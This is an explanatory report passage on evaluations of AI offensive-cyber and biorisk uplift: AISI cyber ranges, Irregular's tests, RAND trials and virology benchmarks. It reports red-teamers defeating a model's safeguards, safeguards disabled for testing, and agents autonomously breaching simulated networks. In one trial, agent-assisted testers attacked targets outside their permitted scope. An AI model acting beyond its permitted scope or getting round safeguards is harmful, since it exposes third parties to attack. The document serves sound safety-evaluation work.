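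Incident reports also show which jobs criminals still do themselves. In the 2026 cases, these were mostly choosing victims and turning stolen data into money, two jobs that technical tests usually don't cover. Criminals may keep these jobs because they want control, so this doesn't prove that a model would do them badly.

The reports are a poor guide to how common such crimes are. Anthropic can see only the use of its own models and says that the cases it published are not typical. Criminals leave no record with any developer if they run open-weight models on their own computers, the method the NYU team used. Anthropic found no cyber misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and says that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to help with attacks. It may have found none because the safeguards worked or because it missed cases.

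Investigators may not know who is responsible, as with PromptLock. Some of the criminals in Anthropic's report used access keys stolen from its customers, so the activity appeared to come from an innocent company. Investigators may also misjudge how much of the work AI did, and early claims can keep circulating after they are corrected. For example, OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), the incident monitor's automatically written entry, describes the attack as happening "without human intervention".

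The missing control group is the hardest problem to fix. Anthropic defines uplift as the harm caused with AI beyond what would have occurred without it, and judges it by an operation's speed, scale and depth. But ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and Anthropic gives no figures for how long similar breaches took before the gang's affiliates used Claude. Comparing the gang's operations before and after it adopted AI would help, although its members, targets and victims' defences might also have changed. A randomised trial, such as the one RAND ran with less skilled attackers, avoids that problem but has to use simulated targets.

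National or European totals can't settle the matter either. Europol says ransomware attacks rose steadily in 2025. It attributes the growing number of ransomware brands to competition between criminals, the aftermath of police action and new technology, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

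## Vulnerability exploitation: from practice targets to simulated networks

The New York University ransomware prototype started inside the computer it attacked. To get inside, an attacker often has to exploit a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading protected files or running a program on someone else's machine. Evaluators can test this skill without harming anyone by letting an agent attack a computer they set up themselves and checking the result. Their main difficulty has been that the tests become too easy as models improve.

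### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In capture-the-flag puzzles, which take their name from hacking contests, the agent must retrieve a hidden string of text called the flag. The agent usually gets a command line, a target and a limit on how many tokens, or word fragments, it may process. The scoring program checks only the string, so an agent that gets the flag in an unintended way also passes.

AISI, the British institute behind the fraud study, has tested models' security skills since 2023. It sorts its puzzles into four levels. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest suit someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst. Apprentice puzzles require one to three years of security experience, practitioner puzzles three to ten, and expert puzzles more than ten.

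No model completed an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at such puzzles 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it within the margin of error. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives average success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4. Every leading model has solved all the puzzles at the basic levels since at least February 2026.

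The puzzles are also artificial. Each tests a narrow skill, and the agent can rely on there being something to find.

### Known flaws in real software

Flaws in real software make a more realistic test. When researchers report a vulnerability, the software's maintainers usually publish a fix and a short description. The flaw is then called a one-day vulnerability, and it still exposes anyone who hasn't installed the fix. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), by Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, tested agents on 15 of these. An agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of them when it had the public description and 7% when it didn't. The other models tested, and two widely used scanning tools, exploited none.

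GPT-4 could therefore exploit flaws that somebody had already found and described, but could rarely find and exploit them on its own. A follow-up the same year, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, reported that several agents working together did better than one when no description was supplied.

ExploitBench is a much harder benchmark built on known flaws. According to MindFort, a security vendor, it contains 20 serious flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, across 13 released versions. To succeed, the agent must force a real copy of the browser to run code the agent has chosen. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100%. The previous model scored 78.5%.

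A perfect score means ExploitBench can no longer distinguish between the best models, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that it doesn't mean the ability has no limit. The same model scored 39.0% on a version of the benchmark rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on another benchmark, ExploitGym. Older flaws may have public write-ups that the model saw in training, which would explain part of the drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder. For browsers, which mostly update themselves, the 39.0% is probably the better measure of the danger. The ability to exploit old flaws matters more for the many other programs that go unpatched for years.

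### Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The main test suite, FrontierCyber, uses current off-the-shelf software and hardware. The agent gets a goal that the evaluators can verify, but nobody has planted a flaw or worked out a route. Some challenges require the agent to discover a zero-day, and others to exploit a known flaw in a realistic set-up. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates from September 2026:

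| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. The difficulty levels are Irregular's predictions, and below the elite level they were poor predictors of the models' success. Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, while Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. A threshold based on a model reaching the "hard" level would therefore be unreliable.

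During the tests, Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system and one in a common browser. Irregular is reporting them to the organisations responsible and has withheld the details. Irregular had switched off one of the browser's protective layers, so an attacker would need another flaw to take over a browser with ordinary settings.

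Irregular also ran ten longer scenarios in which the agent had to plan an attack and recover from setbacks. The average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Scores on short, single-skill tasks changed less, partly because Sol was already close to the maximum on many of them. Sol scored 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, while Astra scored 100% on both. The exception was evasion (getting past security tools), where Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%.

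Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

### The Last Ones

An attack on a company takes many steps, and a small error rate at each step adds up. If an agent completed each of 32 steps 90% of the time and could not retry, it would finish only about 3% of its runs. To finish 30%, it would need to succeed at each step about 96% of the time. Real agents can retry, so they can reach the same result with a lower success rate per attempt, but the accumulation of errors is why a model can do well on puzzles and still fail on a network.

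AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. Its weaknesses form a 32-step chain, from a first survey of the network to control of all of it. The agent starts with access to the network but no passwords. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. AISI records how many steps the agent completes, so even failed runs are informative.

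In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. GPT-5.5 then finished 2 of 10 runs. These samples are too small to rank Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5, since 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

AISI's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives higher figures, 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, a simulated attack on industrial equipment called Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. Developers may update a model without changing its name, so an evaluation result can go out of date unnoticed.

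Both networks were easy targets because they had no defenders and lacked security tools that many companies use, and the agents were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises British organisations on computer security, helped review the design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The network follows many standard defensive practices and has automated security software. The designers planned no way through, so an agent could succeed only by finding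 a weakness they had overlooked.

The agent had to gain administrator control of the research systems without advice on how to do so. It proved its success by recovering a specific secret. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
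| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the test ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but the difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long. The five months AISI spent building the network, which some coverage compared with the five hours, do not show how long human attackers would have needed. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) notes that the comparison is between building a network and breaking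 into one.

AISI notes that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to put both models in its highest category of cyber risk.

GPT-6 Astra's success seems to conflict with Irregular's conclusion, less than three months earlier, that the model could not defeat fully hardened targets. Whether it does depends largely on what "hardened" covers. An attacker may need only one gap among many connected systems, so a carefully designed network can be breached even if most of its parts would resist a direct attack. Zero Energy was also less well protected than its designers had intended.

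### Caveats in both directions

The most important problem was a mistake in the network's set-up that gave the agents access to internal systems they should have had to gain for themselves. They still had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively started as an attacker who is already inside. The result therefore doesn't show that either model could have broken in from outside. The Last Ones doesn't show this either, because it also starts after the attacker has gained access. AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting from inside separately in the next version.

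*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further ways in which the range was easier than a real company. Nobody watched for intruders or responded to alerts. One built-in Windows protection was off because it did not work well on the simulated machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The goal was also narrow, since an agent only had to recover an administrator's secret, not steal useful data, keep its access or do any damage.

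Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. This gave an agent less to search but also fewer mistakes to exploit. Because real companies tend to accumulate mistakes, some may be easier targets than Zero Energy.

The lack of internet access and human guidance probably also held the agents back. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a skilled person steering the agent could have improved the results, which AISI calls "a floor, not a ceiling".

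AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) states that the results do not reflect performance in public use, where the safeguards are on. The difference could be large. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A long attack involves many requests, so even occasional refusals could disrupt it. But AISI researchers took six hours to develop a method that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated its protections, but a set-up problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

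### How fast the time horizon grows

AISI also estimates time horizons, because a few results on two or three ranges are too little to show a trend. Its approach is like the one METR uses for software tasks. AISI assigns each puzzle the time a human expert would need, then works out the longest puzzles a model can solve at a given success rate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, which means AISI would expect it to solve 80% of puzzles that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the ones in the test.

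If the horizon grows steadily, it follows

horizon after t months = starting horizon × 2^(t/d)

where d is the doubling time in months. In November 2025 AISI estimated d at 8 months, which means growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had a new estimate of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI did not yet know whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

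Other groups have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. METR's results for software tasks imply 4.2 months. The agreement makes it less likely that AISI's trend is peculiar to its own puzzles. But all three groups use much the same method, so errors in it could affect all three estimates.

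The human times are one likely source of error, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the puzzles and relied on expert estimates for the rest. By contrast, removing any single model from the data changes the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The larger problem is that the puzzles have become too easy. Only six take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. When a model solves everything, evaluators learn only that its horizon is at least as long as the longest puzzles. AISI can still estimate a horizon by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the maximum on its ranges, but the estimate understates what the models can do. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

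### How far behind open-weight models are

Developers can't monitor or withdraw open-weight models, so defenders have roughly as long to prepare as these models take to catch up with closed ones.

AISI measures the delay by finding a closed model of similar ability and counting the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the most capable open-weight model AISI had tested. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on the puzzles and got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on The Last Ones. The delay was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

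This delay is short, but it makes a considerable difference in ability. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks only about 35% to 55% as long.

Open-weight models are also cheaper, so an attacker can make more attempts. At the developers' list prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro's low price is partly misleading, because the model got less far in The Last Ones. An attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run, but the extra runs won't help if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

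AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra between about January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI cautions that the past lag doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce sudden jumps like those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

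### What autonomous success implies for uplift

AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Its range results correspond to the model-alone condition in the trial design that Vaccaro and colleagues propose. Such results usually provide little evidence about uplift, but the user's skill matters much less when an agent can do the whole job from a one-line goal.

A beginner who gives an unrestricted GPT-6.2 Astra the goal of attacking a network like Zero Energy and then leaves it alone should succeed about as often as the model does, which is between 74% and 100% of the time, allowing for the small number of runs. It seems plausible that beginners with ordinary tools would never succeed, because specialists built the network to resist attack. If so, the absolute uplift would be 74 to 100 percentage points, and the ratio of the two success rates would be infinite.

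Suppose a hypothetical expert team would succeed 60% of the time after a month's work without a language agent. With one, its success rate can rise by at most 40 percentage points, but it might finish in a day for a few hundred dollars. Most of the uplift is then in speed and cost, which a trial that recorded only success or failure would not measure. The team could use the time saved to attack many more targets.

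Both examples assume that the attacker already has everything the evaluators supplied. A real beginner would have to obtain a model without effective safeguards, set up the software that runs the agent, and get access to the target's network. They would then have to turn that access into money or damage, which the criminals in the ransomware cases mostly still did themselves. Some of these steps may be harder for a beginner than the hacking, and the range results provide no evidence about them.

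Real attacks already involve some uplift of the less dramatic kind. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC describes attackers who combine cheap open-weight models with agent software designed for authorised security testing. The agency says these attackers exploit no new kinds of weakness. But the agents are faster and search more thoroughly than people working without such tools, and they cost little to run at scale.

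The NCSC reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen since September. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) had reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both could be true if many existing attackers have switched to AI tools without carrying out many more attacks.

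### What live defences could change

Defenders who notice an intruder can cut off its access. Suppose they have a 5% chance of catching an agent at each of 32 steps. Even an agent that makes no technical mistakes would then reach its goal only 19% of the time. If each attempt cost $168, the attacker would still pay less than $900 per success. But each failure would also close off one of the attacker's ways into the network and alert the target, and a test without defenders doesn't measure either effect.

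Speed also matters, because staff who review alerts every morning have a reasonable chance of interrupting a 15-hour attack but could miss one that takes five hours overnight.

Some evidence suggests that current agents are easy to detect. The NCSC says that the attacks it has seen are noisy and that standard security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Astra's lack of improvement on Irregular's evasion tasks also suggests that stealth is lagging behind other skills. But AISI's agents had no reason to avoid detection, so their behaviour on the ranges doesn't show how stealthy they could be. The NCSC also warns that future attack software may be designed with more emphasis on stealth.

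Defenders can use agents too. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the view of Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use them as freely as attackers can. He expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep pace.

Finding and fixing flaws in advance is more promising. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes how teams from nine public organisations spent a month using leading models to search their published code. They identified 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, and fixed all the critical ones. Some were already known, and agents produced possible flaws much faster than people could check them. The best results still relied heavily on human expertise.

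An attacker has less checking to do than a defender, because running an exploit shows whether it works, and a false alarm leads only to a failed attempt. Defenders have to confirm each flaw and then repair it without breaking a public service. The same model could therefore save an attacker more labour than it saves a defender, even if it is equally good at finding flaws for both.

After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. AISI has said it will add monitoring and real-time responses to its ranges. Testing an agent on the same network with and without defenders would show how much the defenders reduce its success rate. Recording when the defenders first noticed the agent would show whether they had enough time to stop it.

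## The RAND trial of AI help for less skilled attackers

AISI's range tests don't measure how much AI helps people with little training, so it commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) found little evidence that access to AI helped people complete a whole attack. Four weeks after publishing that result, RAND reported that newer AI agents had solved all of the trial's challenges.

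### How the trial worked

Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted security challenges in a RAND trial, half of them with access to AI. RAND divided the participants into skill tiers and reported results for novices and for "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The trial concerned lower-skilled attackers, so it provides no evidence about experts.

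The challenges formed three attack chains, which covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours. Each chain contained a series of questions, so the researchers could see how far participants got as well as whether they finished. They also compared how long participants took.

The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, so the model could explain a step or write some code, but the person had to put the advice into practice.

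Random assignment makes the RAND trial stronger evidence than an earlier study by Meta. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 62 Meta employees spent an hour on a hacking challenge with only a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with a search engine and Llama 3 405B. Everyone worked without the model first, so any improvement in the second hour could have come from practice rather than the model. Also, 23 of the 85 people scheduled did not complete both stages, perhaps because they found the work harder than the others did.

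### What the trial found

Differences in whole-chain completion rates between people with and without AI were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

An uplift of 18 points would be important if real, but the trial was too small to establish it. Suppose that half the participants were novices, that all of them attempted the easiest chain, and that 30% of those without AI finished it. Each group would then have about 39 novices, and the 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −3 to +39 points. RAND would have needed about 115 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 18 points. With 39, it could reliably have detected only a rise from 30%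 to at least 61% or so.

Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger estimate for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", a pattern seen in other studies, where AI helps weaker performers most. But technical participants may simply have had less room to improve on the easiest chain. The 13-point gap between the tiers is less certain than either estimate, because it combines the errors of both.

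Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed, which can bias it. If AI helped some slow participants finish who would otherwise have run out of time, their times would lower the AI group's average speed and hide part of the benefit.

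### What failure on the hard chains can rule out

When nearly everyone in both groups fails, a trial can't distinguish a useless model from one that gets people through most of an attack, but it can rule out a large effect on completion. If none of about 78 people with AI had finished a hard chain, the true completion rate for similar people in similar conditions would almost certainly be below 5%. The 2025 chatbots therefore did not enable many less skilled people to carry out these attacks in a day.

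A small absolute effect could still matter. If AI raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, a trial of this size would probably record at most one success in each group. But among 10,000 people who tried, the expected number of successes would rise from 10 to 100. The result also doesn't cover criminals who work for weeks or in teams.

Attackers also don't always need to do anything difficult. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker reportedly used stolen credentials to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. The trial's result on the easiest chain is more relevant to attacks like this one, and it is also the result that leaves the most room for real uplift.

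### Help with starting and help with executing

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance on every task.

Both kinds can produce the same completion rate. For example, a novice who has a 50% chance of getting through the first question in a chain of five, and a 70% chance at each of the others, finishes 12% of the time. A model that raises the first figure to 80% increases this to 19%, and a model that instead raises each of the other four to 80% increases it to 20%. But someone who already knows how to begin, and so always gets through the first question, would finish 24% of the time with the first model or no model, and 41% of the time with the second,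 given the same chances as the novice on the other four questions.

It is hard to tell the two apart using trial data. Some people reach the later questions only because AI got them past the first, and they may be weaker than those who got there unaided. Their failures would lower the AI group's success rate on later questions, which could hide real help with execution. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it makes the groups comparable only at the start.

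If AI mainly helps people get started, its largest effect on crime may be to increase the number of people who try. A trial can't measure that, because the researchers decide how many people take part. Motivation may also differ outside a trial. Someone who expects to make money may keep going without encouragement from a chatbot, at a point where a volunteer who loses nothing by quitting might give up.

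The University of Edinburgh describes research which found that AI tools helped criminals who were already skilled but did little to lower the skill barrier, because using them well still takes considerable knowledge. Most cybercrime already relies on automated tools and ready-made materials, so a beginner who can rent a working ransomware kit may gain less from a chatbot's introduction to hacking than RAND's novices did.

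### Refusals

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-up messages (16 people, or about one in five of the AI group). RAND says the refusals made participants less efficient.

The trial therefore measured roughly what an ordinary user could get from these models with their safeguards on. It doesn't show how much more people would have achieved without refusals. Comparing participants who were refused with those who weren't wouldn't answer this, because participants who got further may have made more suspicious requests. A third randomly assigned group, using the same models with safeguards off, would have allowed a direct comparison.

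### The same challenges with an agent

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20 in model fees. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to deal with stalled processes.

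Opus 4.6 came out the month after the trial ended, so by the time RAND published the results, they no longer showed what a novice could do with the best available tools.

An agent does much of the work that a chatbot leaves to its user, including describing the problem, running the suggested commands, recognising errors and reporting them back. A novice using a chatbot may do any of these badly, and then the model's knowledge is little help.

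In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) observed this problem at a 24-hour university hacking contest where 41 participants used an AI assistant. Novices wrote vague prompts or kept asking for new answers until one worked, and the researchers concluded that poor prompting had become the main bottleneck. Some participants with little security knowledge but plenty of experience with AI scored competitively. The researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same 17 new challenges, and the best agent scored enough points for second place and cost $96 in model fees. The study had no group without AI, so it doesn't measure uplift, but it suggests that RAND's participants may have got much less help from the chatbots than the models could give.

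RAND's retest changed both the model and the way of using it, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. An agent was already a realistic option when the trial began, since the criminal in Anthropic's 2025 report who stole data for extortion had used Claude Code. Anthropic has since found that the most durable difference between higher-risk attackers and others is the software they build around a model to link the stages of an attack. A trial in which people only chat with a model doesn't test the effect of that software.

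The retest has weaknesses too. No novices took part, so the claim that these attacks are now open to anyone who can install Claude Code is an inference from how simple the prompts were. The inference is reasonable for these challenges, though RAND acknowledges that some non-technical people would find the installation daunting. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, so at least that result overstates how quickly and cheaply an agent could work from a fresh start.

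### A later trial with an agent

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 40 people to carry out a penetration test, an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses, with or without an agent. The researchers matched the participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and gave one member of each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They chose that model partly because it seldom refused authorised security work. Everyone had eight hours to attack a simulated network in which only the outer section was directly reachable. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

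| Measure | Without AI | With the agent | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of security findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| People with a finding on the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | None |
| People who tested targets outside the permitted scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The share of participants who reached the internal network was 50 percentage points higher with AI help. Even with only 20 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 to 76 points, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI-assisted member scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, though the best individual score came from someone working without AI.

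These participants were probably more skilled than RAND's novices, since all 40 gained a foothold in the outer section. Their trial is evidence against concluding from RAND's figures of 18 and 5 points that AI mainly helps beginners, though it doesn't show what a beginner would gain from an agent.

The agent alone had more findings than the average person using it, but it never got inside the network. All 20 assisted participants began by handing the agent the whole task. They then intervened 1,131 times in total, most often to specify what it should do next. The largest share of interventions came after an initial break-in, when the tester was trying to get further, so human judgement may have made the difference at that stage. However, one failed run is weak evidence that the agent couldn't have got inside alone, and stronger models have completed UK AISI's simulated networks without human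 help.

Participants with the agent took 505 actions against forbidden targets, compared with 8 by those without it, though four people took 87% of the 505. Attacking forbidden targets is a serious failure for a professional tester, but a criminal has no permitted scope to respect. A trial that deducted points for such actions would therefore understate how useful the agent is for crime.

A much larger comparison comes from a 72-hour contest on the training platform Hack The Box. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 120 teams using AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams. But teams chose which category to register in, so those using agents may have been stronger to begin with.

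### RAND's recommendations

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers while continuing to develop advanced cyber capabilities. They advise companies to keep fixing known flaws and to prepare for attackers who persist longer with AI's help. Both recommendations fit the finding about early questions, though that finding is uncertain.

They recommend that researchers use standard measures of uplift and focus on bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. This focus would also address the trial's main statistical problem, which is that the effect of AI is hard to detect on a long chain of tasks that almost everyone fails. It would be easier to detect on a single task that a fair number of people can complete without AI.

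They also want policymakers to require developers to report how much uplift their models may provide. This trial took about nine months from start to publication, which is too long to repeat for every release. Another proposal is a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity, which could help show whether uplift in trials leads to more real attacks.

After the retest, Sperisen and colleagues also called for tests with live defenders, but they warned that such tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

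## Weapons knowledge on paper: written tests with and without a model

RAND could let volunteers attack practice computers because nobody else was at risk. Researchers can't do the equivalent with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and laboratory experiments with harmless substitutes are slow and expensive, so most studies assess only written answers and plans. Ho and Berg (2025) found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

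### RAND's planning exercise

RAND also ran an early randomised comparison, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers planning a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet and one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

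Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the feasibility of each plan from 1 to 9. They scored the plans separately, discussed their disagreements at a two-day meeting and then scored them again. RAND combined the two kinds of score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula gives plans with uneven scores a lower rating than a simple average would. One team scored 4.5 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its viability was 2.37 rather than 2.9.

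Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. A gap of at least that size would arise about 64% of the time if the models made no difference. No plan reached the "satisfactory" range, and RAND concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models could help with.

That conclusion is too strong for a comparison with only four internet-only teams. The published scores give a 95% confidence interval from about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of having a model, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Walsh (2024) argued soon afterwards that the findings should not be considered conclusive.

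Who was on the team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or language models scored 1.25 and 2.12 despite having a model. Another extra team, skilled at getting round safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. RAND credited its biology score mainly to diligent reading of published research. But the graders did not discuss this team's plan, and discussion lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

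One of the models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. Like RAND's later hacking trial, the exercise therefore doesn't show what the model could have contributed without safeguards. A year later, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, by two other RAND authors (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), argued from examples that newer models could already guide motivated users.

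### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, contains questions about how to fix laboratory work that has gone wrong. Ho and Berg explain that the answers were meant to be impossible to find online. Many questions depend on tacit knowledge, which people usually acquire by doing the work. In the version described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, 172 of the 279 questions require an image.

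Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The score is so low partly because each question lists several statements, and a person gets credit only for judging all of them correctly. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, would get credit for about 22% of such questions.

Leading models have scored higher than the experts on this test. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 57.4%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 still includes the test among its evaluations of biological risk.

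Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative than two other common benchmarks. In part of LAB-Bench, models must find errors planted in published laboratory instructions, but an attacker could look up the correct version. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark often resembles a science quiz. Even so, Ho and Berg consider a high score on any of the three tests ambiguous, and treat a low score as clear evidence of low risk.

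OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote a similar test and never published it, to keep the questions out of training data. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model tested scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above the experts' consensus score of 80%.

### Novices with hours to work

Benchmark scores measure what a model can do alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use a model's knowledge. Researchers from the AI data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave tasks from eight sets, including the VCT, to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for many of the questions to 13 hours for a virology design task.

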